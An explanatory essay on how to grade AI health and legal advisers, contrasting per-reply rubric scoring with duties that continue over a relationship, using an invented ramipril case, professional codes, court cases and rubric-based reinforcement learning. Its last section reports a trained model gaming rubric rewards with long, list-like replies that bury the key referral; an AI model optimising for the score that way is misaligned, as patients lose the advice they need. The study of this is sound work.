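# Grading AI Advisers on Single Responses and on Duties That Last Through a Professional Relationship

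## One reply and one relationship: the two things a grader can score

An AI adviser is software built on a large language model that advises people on their own affairs, such as a new medicine, a tenancy dispute, a pension or poor sleep. Some are general chatbots that people use for advice, and others are products that a hospital, bank or law firm set up for the purpose. Doctors, lawyers and investment advisers do similar work, but they have duties that continue after any one conversation, such as following up on a test result or correcting advice that new facts have made wrong. Developers mostly train and test AI advisers by scoring one reply at a time.

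Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents*, describe most current health agents as "reactive" and "episodic" because they handle each question in isolation and do not track unresolved goals or worries. When a product does span several sessions, its designers have often treated continuity as only a matter of storing and summarising old conversations. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, cite a meta-analysis of evaluations of agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) in which 83% of the evaluations looked at technical correctness and 5% at behaviour over time. These figures do not establish whether a grade for one reply is a bad guide to behaviour over the rest of the relationship.

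### How a score becomes training

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then adjust it, and one of their main methods is reinforcement learning. In rough outline, the model receives a prompt, such as a patient's question about a new drug, and writes several replies. A scorer gives each reply a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then changes the model's weights to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely and replies like the low-scoring ones less likely.

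In one common version, the algorithm compares each reply with the average of its group. If four replies score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, so the first reply becomes more likely, the last becomes less likely and the middle two stay about as likely as before. Over many thousands of prompts, these adjustments shape how the model answers. Training may also change behaviour that the scorer never examines, but only as a side effect.

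A program can check an answer in arithmetic, but advice seldom has one right answer, so developers write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for scoring a response or a record of conduct. A rubric for the question about the new drug might award points for naming the blood test that should follow the prescription, award a few more for plain language, and deduct points for telling the patient that no monitoring is necessary. Doctors can write such criteria, but they can't read every reply that a training run produces, so developers use an LLM judge, a second language model that marks each criterion as met or unmet. A program combines the judge's verdicts and the weights into a single score.

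The same apparatus serves for testing. The only difference is that the developer reports the score and leaves the model's weights alone.

### Turns, sessions and the time between them

A grader can score a turn, a session, or a relationship. A turn is one message and its reply. A session is one continuous conversation or visit. A relationship includes all the sessions with the same client and the time between them. That time matters a good deal in medicine, because tests fall due and conditions worsen between sessions.

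A trajectory is the dated record of everything the client, the adviser and the world did during a relationship or a simulated part of one. Besides transcripts, it includes events such as a missed appointment or a laboratory result that nobody opened. A grader can tell two behaviors apart only if the record shows the difference. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues mention a benchmark for web agents that gives a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details in the process. A grader with the full record of actions could tell the two apart.

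Single-response grading, also called per-turn grading, means scoring one reply, given the conversation that precedes it. Many tests labelled "multi-turn" still work this way. The test's makers supply the earlier turns, including the adviser's, the model under test writes the next reply, and the judge grades only that reply. Such a test can show whether the model makes good use of the earlier conversation. But the model did not choose the earlier questions or give the earlier advice, and nothing happens afterwards as a result of its reply. Other tests use a simulated client, a model or an actor playing the patient or investor, who responds to each reply, so the model under test writes all of the adviser's turns.

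A decision moment is a time when the adviser could act, including times when the client has sent no message. A chat log does not show those silent occasions. A language model produces nothing until a program calls it, so whether an adviser can act on a day when the client sends no message depends on whether the product around the model provides a calendar, access to test results, and permission to write first. If it provides none of these, the people who designed the product, rather than the model, may be at fault when the adviser does not act.

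### A patient on ramipril

In an invented example, a GP has just prescribed ramipril to a patient with high blood pressure and no known kidney disease, and the patient asks an AI adviser about it. Ramipril is an angiotensin-converting enzyme (ACE) inhibitor, a type of drug that relaxes and widens the blood vessels (*Ramipril*, HSE, Ireland's health service). These drugs can also impair kidney function and raise potassium in the blood, a condition known as hyperkalaemia. *Treatment of Acute Hyperkalaemia in Adults*, the UK Kidney Association's guideline by Alfonzo, Harrison and colleagues (2026), puts the threshold at 5.5 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) and reports that roughly 10% of outpatients develop hyperkalaemia within a year of starting a drug of this family. Severe cases can disturb the heart's rhythm and stop the heart.

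| Day | What reaches the adviser | What is open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The patient is starting ramipril and asks about it | A blood test for kidney function and potassium, due within one to two weeks |
| 14 | No message and no result | The blood test, at the end of its window |
| 16 | The patient asks only whether ibuprofen is fine for a sore knee | The blood test, now late, and the choice of painkiller |
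| 30 | The patient reports weakness and a potassium result of 6.1 mmol/L | How urgent this is, what to stop, and whether the patient took the ibuprofen |

NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, tells doctors to measure potassium and kidney function before starting such a drug and again one to two weeks later. That recommendation covers adults with chronic kidney disease. The NHS's Specialist Pharmacy Service gives the same interval for people treated for high blood pressure, but shortens it to seven days for those at higher risk, including people with diabetes or existing kidney trouble. Alfonzo and colleagues also recommend one to two weeks. They note that KDIGO, an international body for kidney guidelines, allows two to four weeks, so the British and KDIGO windows overlap only on day 14.

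An attentive professional would answer what the patient asked, then check that a first blood test came before the prescription, agree a date for the second, and make a note to look for the result. They would ask about other medicines, including painkillers bought without a prescription. They would also safety-net, which means telling the patient what to watch for, over what period, and what to do if it happens. With ramipril, the things to watch for include vomiting and diarrhoea, because under the "sick day rules" that Alfonzo and colleagues describe, patients pause drugs of this kind during a dehydrating illness.

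On day 14, the note comes up and there is no result. The professional contacts the patient, asks whether they had the test, and then finds the result or helps arrange the test. This is follow-up, which means returning to an open matter without waiting for the client to raise it.

Hearing nothing at this point is weak evidence that all is well. Alfonzo and colleagues cite a large population study in which fewer than a third of new users of these drugs had a potassium test within 30 days, and only 76% had one within a year. A missing result most likely means that nobody took a blood sample. The adviser also cannot rely on the patient to feel ill first, because RQIA, the health regulator in Northern Ireland, warns that the symptoms of even severe hyperkalaemia can be non-specific or absent before the heart stops.

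The benefit of the test is less settled than the guidance might suggest. In one study of patients with diabetes, those who had their potassium monitored in their first year on such drugs had half the risk of a hospital admission, emergency visit or death associated with high potassium. But in two large cohort studies, patients who had follow-up tests were no less likely to die within 30 days, and they went to hospital more often with kidney injury or high potassium. It is hard to conclude from this that testing does harm, because doctors may be quicker to test patients they already worry about, and tests find problems that would otherwise go unrecorded. Alfonzo and colleagues report both findings and still give their highest grade to testing at one to two weeks, so a grader can treat the test as a duty with a deadline.

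**Day 16.** The patient asks about ibuprofen, a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID). Alfonzo and colleagues list NSAIDs among the medicines that add to the risk of hyperkalaemia in people on ACE inhibitors. The NHS's *Taking ramipril with other medicines and herbal supplements* includes ibuprofen among the medicines that patients should tell their doctor about. Patient.info's *Can I take Ramipril and Ibuprofen together?* warns more strongly that the combination significantly raises the risk of sudden kidney failure. It suggests paracetamol as the safer painkiller for most people on ramipril, and says those who must take ibuprofen should use the lowest dose for the shortest time and speak to their GP.

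So the answer to the question as asked is "not without checking first, and try paracetamol". An attentive professional would also ask whether the patient has already taken any ibuprofen, and for how long, and would bring up the blood test, which the patient did not mention. Two days earlier, the test was a routine check on the last day of its window. It matters more now because a second drug may be acting on the kidneys, and nobody knows how they have responded to the first. NICE advises that potassium may need more frequent monitoring when a patient takes a drug like ramipril alongside other medicines that raise potassium, and this patient has had no monitoring since starting the drug.

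The day 30 potassium result of 6.1 mmol/L falls in the band that Alfonzo and colleagues class as moderate, from 6.0 to 6.4. If the patient felt well, they would advise repeating the test within a day or so, because a long delay in getting a sample to the laboratory can cause a falsely high reading. In one English study, only 36.8% of patients with a first result above 6.0 still had a raised level when retested. But this patient reports weakness, which can be a symptom of high potassium, and the guidance for a moderate result in someone who is unwell is to refer them to hospital. An electrocardiogram there will show whether the heart is affected.

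The guidance on the drug itself takes a little more care to apply:

- For patients with high blood pressure, the Specialist Pharmacy Service says to stop the ACE inhibitor above 6.0 mmol/L, along with any other medicine that may raise potassium, and to seek urgent specialist advice.
- NICE sets the stopping point at 6.0 or more once the patient has come off other medicines that promote hyperkalaemia. Read literally, that puts the ibuprofen first in line.
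- Alfonzo and colleagues would stop the drug at 6.0 or more unless the patient qualifies for a potassium binder, a medicine that removes potassium through the gut. Binders are for persistent hyperkalaemia in people with heart failure or fairly advanced kidney disease, and nothing known about this patient fits.

Given all of this, an attentive professional on day 30 would send the patient to hospital that same day and tell them to take no more ibuprofen or ramipril until a doctor there has seen them, even though the NHS ordinarily tells patients to talk to their doctor before stopping ramipril because their blood pressure may rise. The professional would ask when the sample was taken and what the patient has been taking for the knee, and pass the answers on with the history, including the test that was due by day 14. Afterwards they would find out what the hospital decided, since someone will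 have to decide how to treat the blood pressure from then on.

Suppose two AI advisers each help the same patient over these thirty days. An LLM judge separately scores each adviser's three replies, from days 0, 16 and 30, using a rubric written for that day's message. An experienced GP reads both trajectories in full and decides which adviser looked after the patient better. Could we tell the good adviser from the poor one using only the scores for the separate replies?

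## What professionals owe between and after consultations

The GP can't decide which adviser looked after the ramipril patient better until someone settles what an adviser owed that patient on days when no message came. Professional codes and court decisions define such duties for doctors, lawyers and investment advisers. The medical and legal codes bind licensed people, so a chatbot can't breach them, but they describe what clients can reasonably expect from an adviser and the limits of those expectations.

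### Doctors: results, reviews and endings

The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes a code of ethics for US doctors. Under the AMA's *Reporting Clinical Test Results* (2022), doctors should adopt or press for procedures for telling patients when to expect a result, how they will receive it, and what to do if it has not arrived by then. A patient told only "we'll be in touch" may well assume from silence that everything is fine, but one who knows that the result was due by day 14 can ring the surgery on day 15 if it hasn't come.

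Doctors can't leave follow-up entirely to the patient. According to the *1-hour Reviewing Performance Activity*, a training exercise from the Australian indemnity provider MIPS, the duty to follow up covers results, referrals, treatments and appointments, and it matters most when the doctor expects or has found something abnormal. MIPS warns its members that courts will probably side with a patient who assumed that no news was good news. It cites *Tai v Hatzistavrou*, a 1999 case in which a gynaecologist recommended a procedure to investigate bleeding after the menopause. The procedure never took place, and the court faulted him for failing to follow it up.

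The General Medical Council registers doctors in the UK and sets their professional standards. Its *Good medical practice* (2023) uses "must" for a legal or ethical duty and "should" for one that may not apply or that outside factors may prevent a doctor from meeting. Before doctors go off duty, delegate or refer, they must be confident that the people taking over have the information they need. When their own part in a patient's care ends, they must check, where practical, that a named clinician or team has taken responsibility. Their notes should usually include the actions they agreed, any decision to take no action, and when someone should review that decision. These notes let a reader tell whether a doctor chose to wait or forgot to act, which might not be clear from a transcript of the consultation.

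The duties become more concrete once a doctor prescribes something. The GMC's *Good practice in proposing, prescribing, providing and managing medicines and devices* says doctors must make sure that suitable arrangements exist for monitoring, follow-up and review, even for a one-off prescription. The GMC stresses review where authoritative guidance recommends blood tests, as it does for ramipril. Doctor and patient should also agree a review date, and the doctor should explain what to do if the patient has side effects or stops the medicine early. At each review, the GMC expects the doctor to confirm that the patient is taking the medicine as directed and that it is still needed, effective and tolerated. An adviser with access only to chat messages would miss a repeat request that comes earlier or later than expected, which may be a sign that the patient isn't following the prescription.

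"Suitable arrangements" can include a recall list kept by the practice, so the prescriber need not track review dates personally. MDDUS's *Stopping medicines when patients default from review*, advice from a British indemnity organisation, describes such lists as a way to raise an alert when someone fails to attend. If the list fails, the patient can miss the test even if the prescriber's reasoning was sound. The Lincolnshire LMC's *Performance matters* describes a recent, broadly similar case in which a delay in acting on abnormal blood results harmed a patient. The LMC, a committee that represents local GPs, adds that England's care regulator asks about results systems when it inspects practices.

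Doctors also have duties when they stop treating a patient. Lagay (2001), in *Right to Choose Patients and Duty Not to Neglect*, sets out the older AMA position, under which doctors could choose their patients but could not neglect a patient whose case they had taken on. The AMA (2016) lists continuity of care among patients' rights, including notice and reasonable help with other arrangements if a doctor stops treatment that the patient still needs. The AMA's *Terminating a Patient-Physician Relationship* (2022) requires enough notice for the patient to find another doctor, and help with the transfer where appropriate. Its guidance also includes telling patients at the start about foreseeable obstacles to continuity. This seems sensible for AI advisers too, since their makers may withdraw them as soon as the next year.

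The GMC's *Ending your professional relationship with a patient* is stricter about acceptable reasons. A doctor may end the relationship when trust has broken down so far that good care is impossible, but not solely because the patient complained or costs too much to treat. Except in cases such as violence, the doctor should first tell the patient that it may end, try to repair the relationship and consult a colleague. Once the decision is final, the doctor must explain it, pass on the records promptly and make sure that care continues for patients who cannot arrange it themselves. A practice that closes should give its patients advance notice and, where relevant, arrange their continuing care. Such a closure is probably the nearest human counterpart to a company shutting down an AI adviser.

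### Memory is only part of continuity

The codes use "continuity" freely, and health researchers have used it to mean several different things. In *Continuity of care*, Haggerty, Reid and colleagues (2003) looked for a common meaning across primary care, mental health, nursing and the care of particular diseases. They identified 2,439 documents and reviewed 583. They define continuity as the degree to which a patient experiences a series of separate healthcare events as coherent, connected and consistent with their medical needs and personal circumstances. Because continuity always concerns one patient's care over time, it cannot be measured from a single conversation, although a warm and clear conversation may be excellent care.

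Haggerty and colleagues found three types in every discipline:

- Informational continuity is the use of past events and personal circumstances to make today's care suit the patient.
- Management continuity is a consistent and coherent approach to a condition that adapts as the patient's needs change.
- Relational continuity is an ongoing relationship with one or more clinicians.

Lin and colleagues complain that designers of health agents reduce continuity to storing and summarising old conversations. Under this scheme, such products offer informational continuity and little else. An adviser with good storage could retrieve the ramipril prescription on day 16 and use it to answer the question about ibuprofen. It might still have no plan for the overdue blood test, and such planning belongs to management continuity. The boundary between the two types isn't perfectly clear, since a plan also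 has to be kept as information. *Continuity of Care Across Hospital-to-Community Transitions* applies the scheme to hospital discharge and places pending test results and follow-up plans under informational continuity.

Relational continuity is the hardest type to transfer to software, but it affects the other two. *Investigating the impact of primary care networks on continuity of care*, a study of English general practice, cites research in which an ongoing relationship makes continuity of information and management easier to maintain, partly because patients tell a trusted doctor more. A patient who expects an adviser to scold them for taking ibuprofen may not mention it.

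Haggerty and colleagues also warn that many measures count the pattern of visits, such as how often a patient sees the same doctor, without assessing whether the patient experienced the care as connected. A care pathway or a case manager may help produce continuity, but neither is continuity itself. Patients and clinicians may also experience the same care differently, so the GP who reads the two trajectories could approve of an adviser that the patient found disjointed.

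### A danger discovered after the only visit

In August 1972, Dr Morton Barke fitted Donna Sue Tresemer with a Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that sits in the womb. He saw her only once. About two years later, doctors began to seriously question the device's safety, and it soon left the market. Tresemer sued in 1976. She alleged that Barke had learned of the danger and failed to warn her, and that she had not discovered the cause of her injury until May 1975.

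In *Tresemer v. Barke* (1978), three judges of the California Court of Appeal revived Tresemer's claim, which a trial judge had dismissed without a trial. They found no case against Barke over fitting the device, because he had produced unopposed evidence that doctors considered it safe and effective in 1972. But they held that Tresemer could sue him for failing to warn her. The danger had arisen from the doctor-patient relationship, so for this purpose the relationship continued.

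The judges' reasoning was partly practical. The maker of a prescription product has no sure way to reach patients, so it usually meets its own duty by warning doctors. If the doctor then keeps quiet, it is hard to see who will tell the patient. The judges relied on the legal commentator Prosser for the view that such a duty requires only reasonable care. They left for trial whether Barke had known of the danger or done anything wrong.

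The case is useful to a grader because, on the evidence before the court, an examiner who scored the first appointment on what doctors knew in 1972 would have had no reason to deduct marks. It would be a stretch, though, to read *Tresemer* as imposing a general duty to reread the medical literature for every former patient, because it is one state appeal court's decision about a device still inside an identifiable patient and a doctor who had allegedly learned of the danger.

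Limitation periods, the legal deadlines for suing, can also depend on where one piece of care ends and the next begins. The period often starts when the mistake happens, but under the continuous-treatment doctrine, which some US states apply, it starts only when the course of treatment ends. New York gives patients two and a half years from the last treatment, provided the treatment was for the same illness, injury or condition. In *Borgia v. City of New York* (1962), the state's highest court reasoned that it would be absurd to make patients interrupt a doctor's attempts to put things right in order to sue that doctor.

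New York's courts, however, count treatment as continuous only while it is for the same condition. Remaining a doctor's patient is not enough, and the statute excludes check-ups that patients request only to learn how they are. If a GP mishandles a patient's blood pressure and then spends three years treating their eczema, those three years don't extend the deadline for suing over the blood pressure.

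The *Tresemer* judges instead treated a late failure to warn as a separate wrong, so the special time limit for medical negligence did not apply to it. Both approaches can help someone divide a trajectory into pieces for grading. Under the first, advice on day 0 and a missed test on day 14 belong to one episode of care, and a grader should read them together. Under the second, silence on day 14 can be a failure even if the advice on day 0 was exactly right.

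### Lawyers: finishing the matter and saying when it is finished

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which US states adopt with their own changes. Rule 1.3 requires lawyers to act with reasonable diligence and promptness. The official comments in the Massachusetts version, *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 1.3*, illustrate the harm of delay with the extreme example of a lawyer who overlooks a limitation period and destroys the client's legal position. Even when delay does no legal damage, it can make a client anxious and undermine their trust in the lawyer.

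A lawyer should also carry every matter through to its conclusion unless the relationship ends properly first. According to the comment in the Missouri Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Rules*, a relationship limited to one matter ends when that matter does. The end is less clear for long-standing clients, who may assume that the lawyer is still looking after their affairs. Under the ABA's comment, the lawyer should therefore clear up any doubt, preferably in writing. For example, if a client has just lost a case and they haven't agreed who would handle an appeal, the lawyer must discuss the possibility of appeal before giving up responsibility for the matter, even if someone else will bring the appeal.

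In a disciplinary case available from FindLaw, a lawyer represented his clients effectively at first and then delayed the resolution of their case. The Indiana Supreme Court found misconduct and noted the anguish that the delay had no doubt caused. A grader who sampled only his early work might have scored him well.

The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.4*, on communication, requires lawyers to keep the client reasonably informed about the status of the matter and, as a separate duty, to respond promptly to reasonable requests for information. Minnesota has adopted the same wording, which the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes publishes with a comment that clients need such communication to take part effectively in their own case. An adviser that can only reply to messages can answer requests, but it can't tell a client that a hearing has moved unless the client happens to write.

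Under Rule 1.16, a lawyer who withdraws must take reasonably practicable steps to protect the client, such as giving notice, allowing time to find another lawyer, handing over papers and refunding unearned fees. According to the comments, this duty applies even if the client dismissed the lawyer unfairly.

Lawyers sometimes fall short of these standards. Fucile (2024), in *Hard at Work*, reports that 9% of disciplinary cases in Washington State's 2023 report included a breach of the diligence rule. This figure covers only cases that reached discipline, so it doesn't measure how often lawyers neglect their clients.

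### Investment advisers, brokers and pension trustees

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, distinguishes two jobs that can look alike to a customer. An investment adviser sells advice, often for a yearly percentage of the client's savings. A broker carries out trades and may recommend them, commonly for a commission. On the same day in June 2019, the SEC issued an interpretation of the adviser's duties and adopted a rule for brokers called Regulation Best Interest.

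Under the interpretation, an adviser's duty of care includes giving advice and monitoring throughout the relationship. How often the adviser must do so depends on the client's best interest and the scope they have agreed on. An adviser who charges a periodic fee on the client's assets in an ongoing relationship has a fairly extensive duty to monitor. One who sells a single financial plan for a single fee is unlikely to have that duty unless the client and adviser have agreed to it. An adviser who learns that the client has retired or divorced, or that a relevant tax law has changed, may have to ask again about the client's circumstances. The SEC applies the same duty to registered robo-advisers, which deliver their advice through software.

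A broker's duty is narrower. Regulation Best Interest requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation, but creates no general duty to monitor the investment afterwards. The broker must disclose the scope of the service, including whether it involves monitoring. If the broker agrees to review an account at set intervals, the SEC treats silence at a review as an implicit recommendation to hold, which is also subject to the best-interest standard.

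Single-response grading therefore works well for a single trade. A grader who asks whether a recommendation suited the customer on the facts available that day is applying roughly the legal standard. A grader who marked the broker down because the shares fell a year later, or because nobody telephoned the customer when they fell, would be applying a standard from a different job.

Pension trustees, by contrast, have a duty that continues after they choose investments. In *Tibble v. Edison International*, members of a company retirement plan complained that it offered retail-priced mutual funds when nearly identical funds were available more cheaply. The plan had added three of the six funds in 1999, and the members sued in 2007, outside a six-year limit. The lower courts ruled that it was too late to challenge those three unless circumstances had changed enough to require a fresh review.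 In 2015 the US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a trustee's continuing duty to monitor investments and remove imprudent ones is separate from the duty to choose them well. The members could therefore sue over a failure to monitor the funds during the six years before they sued, even though the plan had added the funds earlier.

As in *Tresemer*, the judges in *Tibble* separated the original choice from what came after it. *Tibble* establishes that a grader should look for monitoring, but the Court did not decide how often a trustee should review a fund or how thorough each review should be.

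### When one good answer is enough

Much professional help carries no lasting duty, and an adviser shouldn't lose marks for not providing a service it never took on. The ABA's Rule 6.5 covers services such as legal advice lines, where neither side expects the lawyer to keep helping after the call. The caller is still a client, and the lawyer must get informed consent to the limited service. If a short call isn't enough for the problem, the lawyer may still give advice but must also say that the caller needs more help. Outside such programmes, Rule 1.2 lets a lawyer and client agree on a narrower scope if the limit is reasonable and the client gives informed consent.

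Finance also limits what agreement can change. The SEC lets adviser and client shape their relationship, but the adviser can't ask the client to waive the duty as a whole. In medicine, the AMA's *Patient-Physician Relationships* (2026) accepts that every relationship differs and changes over time, but holds doctors to respect, good communication and competence throughout. Even a one-off prescription needs arrangements for monitoring, whether or not the prescriber will carry them out.

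In the ramipril example, the GP prescribed the drug, so the GMC's duty to arrange monitoring falls on the GP rather than the AI adviser. If the adviser is a general chatbot that the patient opened at home, the advice line is probably the fairest comparison. Such a chatbot has no duty to message the patient on day 14, but on day 0 it should tell the patient about the blood test, make clear that it will not check whether the test happens, and say who should.

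Suppose instead that the GP's surgery supplied the adviser, connected it to the laboratory and told patients that it would help them with their new medicines. The patient then has good reason to expect a message on day 14. The surgery also remains responsible. Under the GMC's *Delegation and referral*, the person who delegates and the colleague who accepts the work share accountability for safe delegation. That guidance is about colleagues, and a regulator can't hold software to account, so if anything more of the responsibility stays with the surgery.

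An intermediate case is a chatbot that writes "I'll check in with you in two weeks" when the product has no way to send a message. Like the broker who agrees to monitor an account, the chatbot has widened its role by making the promise. A grader can hold it to that promise, and arguably should mark the reply down on day 0, because the patient may now stop keeping track of the test.

### How much continuity matters, and how often it fails

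The best-known evidence on continuity of care and survival is a 2018 systematic review by Pereira Gray and colleagues. It covered 22 studies, from nine countries, of how consistently patients saw the same doctor. Greater continuity was associated with significantly lower mortality in 18 of the studies. Three found no association, and one had mixed results. A 2020 review by Baker and colleagues, limited to primary care, found that greater continuity was associated with lower mortality from any cause in nine of twelve studies.

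These studies are observational, and people who are becoming seriously ill tend to see more doctors, so failing health could cause both the low continuity and the deaths. Researchers can adjust for recorded illness, but some illness may go unrecorded. The studies in the 2018 review also varied too much in method for the reviewers to combine them into one estimate. Baker and colleagues noted that the studies proposed explanations, such as a doctor's greater knowledge of the patient and the patient's greater trust, without testing them.

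I would be wary of carrying the result over to software.

 the reason being that most of these studies measure how often a patient sees the same person. A chatbot is the same adviser every time in that sense, and may still have no record of the last conversation. The mortality figures support the general idea that care over time deserves study, but they can't tell a developer how many lives a reminder on day 14 would save.

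The evidence on missed results is more direct. In 2012, Callen and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of outpatients, 17 of them from the US. The share of results that nobody followed up ranged from 6.8% (79 of 1,163) to 62% (125 of 202) for laboratory tests, and from 1.0% to 35.7% for imaging. Consequences included missed cancer diagnoses. An earlier review by Callen's group found similarly wide ranges among hospital patients. Because the studies covered different tests and settings, the middle of a range is not a reliable estimate of the normal rate. Electronic systems for managing results tended to help, though the reviewers found little quantitative evidence on them.

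These figures concern tests that were done. Alfonzo and colleagues report low rates of potassium testing among new users of drugs like ramipril, where tests came late or never happened. An adviser connected to a laboratory's results would easily catch an unread result, but to catch a missing test it would also need information about which tests were due.

### The four parts of a duty

"Follow up appropriately" is too vague for two graders to apply the same way. A grader needs to know what starts the duty, how long the adviser has, what the adviser must do, and what ends it. The table breaks some of the duties above into these four parts. Where a code or court leaves a part open, the entry is a reasonable reading.

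| Duty | Trigger | Time allowed | Act required | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test after starting ramipril | The patient starts the drug | One to two weeks | Arrange the test and look for the result | Someone has read the result, acted on it and told the patient |
| Medicine review | The agreed date, or an oddly timed repeat request | By the agreed date, or promptly after the request | Check use, need, effect and side effects | A recorded decision and a new review date |
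| Ending medical care | The doctor decides to withdraw | Long enough for the patient to find another doctor | Give notice, pass on records and help with transfer | Another clinician or team has taken over |
| Danger discovered later | The doctor learns of a serious hazard from past treatment | Reasonable, with no fixed period | Take reasonable care to warn the patient | The patient has the warning, or reasonable attempts to reach them have failed |
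| Possible appeal | The client loses, with no agreement about an appeal | While the client can still appeal | Discuss the possibility with the client | The client has decided and knows who, if anyone, will act |
| Ongoing investment advice | A review falls due, or the client's circumstances change | As often as the client's interest and the agreed scope require | Review the advice and update the client's details | A decision to change or keep the advice, until the next review |

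The codes are vaguest about deadlines, relying on words such as "reasonable" and "promptly". This is sensible because a potassium result of 6.1 mmol/L needs faster action than a routine cholesterol test. The specific deadline usually comes from another source, such as a clinical guideline, a court's calendar or a contract. Even the guidelines disagree on timing for ramipril, so a grader who fails an adviser for waiting until day 20 is applying the British window rather than KDIGO's.

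A duty can remain open after the adviser has acted on it. If the adviser sends a reminder on day 14 and the patient doesn't reply, the blood test is still outstanding. Completing an investment review closes the duty only until the next review is due. A client can also close a matter by refusing advice. The GMC requires doctors to respect a patient's right to do this, so a patient who understands the risk and declines the blood test has settled the question for now, though the doctor must still decide whether to keep prescribing.

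The hardest case is a patient who doesn't refuse monitoring but never turns up for it. MDDUS asks whether a doctor should withdraw a medicine from someone who repeatedly misses monitoring. Stopping ramipril would remove the risk from an unmonitored drug but leave the patient's blood pressure untreated. Sending more reminders would leave the patient on a drug whose effect on the kidneys nobody has checked. Either course might be defensible for a particular patient, so a grader would need to see the adviser's reasons and the record of attempts to reach the patient, as well as the final decision.

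## How a rubric scores a single response, and what the score leaves out

A developer who wants an AI adviser to mention the ramipril patient's blood test can put the test in a rubric and train on the score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025; final version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, 2026) describes the method that later researchers treat as standard. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small language model on about 20,000 medical prompts and tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics that doctors wrote (National Law Review, *HealthBench*). The best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on a judge's overall mark out of ten.

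### From a prompt to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 replies to each prompt and scored them against a rubric that belonged to that prompt alone. A stronger model wrote the rubrics from reference answers. The LLM judge marked each criterion 1 (met) or 0 (unmet), and the reward was the weighted average of these verdicts:

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, wⱼ is the weight of criterion j and cⱼ is the judge's verdict on it. Dividing by the total weight keeps scores between 0 and 1, so long and short rubrics are comparable. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. They worded warnings positively ("avoids misinformation"), so a reply earns credit for avoiding a mistake. Other rubrics use negative weights for mistakes. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes grading software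 that subtracts penalties from the numerator, leaves the denominator unchanged and sets any result below 0 to 0.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one mark out of ten. This did somewhat better than the weighted average, but it makes it harder to see why a reply got its mark.

Suppose a developer writes the following rubric for day 0 of the ramipril case, with weights that add up to 40, and the model produces four replies.

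| Criterion | Weight | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains correctly what ramipril does and how to take it | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Names the side effects that need urgent help | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Asks about other medicines, including painkillers | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Asks about kidney disease, diabetes and pregnancy | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains when to pause the drug during a dehydrating illness | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
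| Uses plain language | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tells the patient to have a blood test within one to two weeks | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | 40 | 0.900 | 0.925 | 0.800 | 0.775 |
| **Advantage** | | +0.68 | +1.02 | −0.68 | −1.02 |

The last row comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems and that Gunjal and colleagues also used. GRPO compares each reply with its group's average, as in the earlier example, but also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread:

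Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

In the table the average is 0.85 and the standard deviation is about 0.074.

Reply 2 is the only one that leaves out the blood test, and training reinforces it most. It loses 3 of the 40 points for the omission. Reply 1 includes the test but loses 4 points for difficult language, so it comes second.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that a reply's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other replies to the same prompt. If all four replies had left out the blood test, that criterion would have lowered every score equally, and training would not have favored including the test. A small weight can matter a great deal when the replies are otherwise alike. If one reply scores 1.0 and the other three score 0.925 because they omit the test, the advantages are +1.5 and −0.5. They would be the same whether the test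 were worth 1 point or 30.

### How other merits outweigh a missing test

The developer could give the blood test more weight. If it were worth 10 points instead of 3, bringing the total to 47, Reply 1 would score 0.915 and Reply 2 would score 0.787. But someone would have to predict the decisive criterion for every prompt, and a reply could still make up some of the loss with easy points on other criteria.

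*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training another small model, Qwen3-4B, on weighted sums of medical criteria. The model's score on HealthBench's case-by-case criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a set of criteria that doctors had agreed on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The doctors' criteria, which were not used in training, test whether the reply gets the main decision right for the user. When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, the trained model produced nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in a long text.

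The same researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to find out what the reward favored. Naming an extra item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by 0.9 points, about as much as the score moved when they only reworded an answer. LLM judges produced all of these scores, so the scores don't measure harm to patients. But a model gets the same points for meeting an easy criterion as for meeting a hard one of equal weight, so it has an incentive to favor the easy ones.

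Their remedy was to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the reply meets every criterion in it. In the ramipril rubric, the blood test could share a group with the questions about other medicines and the advice on dehydrating illness. Reply 2 would then lose all 15 points in that group and score 0.625. If plain language and the explanation of the drug formed another group, Reply 1 would lose 12 points and score 0.70, which puts the two replies in the right order. In the experiments, grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss on the doctors' criteria. A fuller version, which also listed faults that void a whole group, reached 36.8, well below the untrained model's 54.1. However, the untrained model was more cautious and failed most of the case-by-case requirements.

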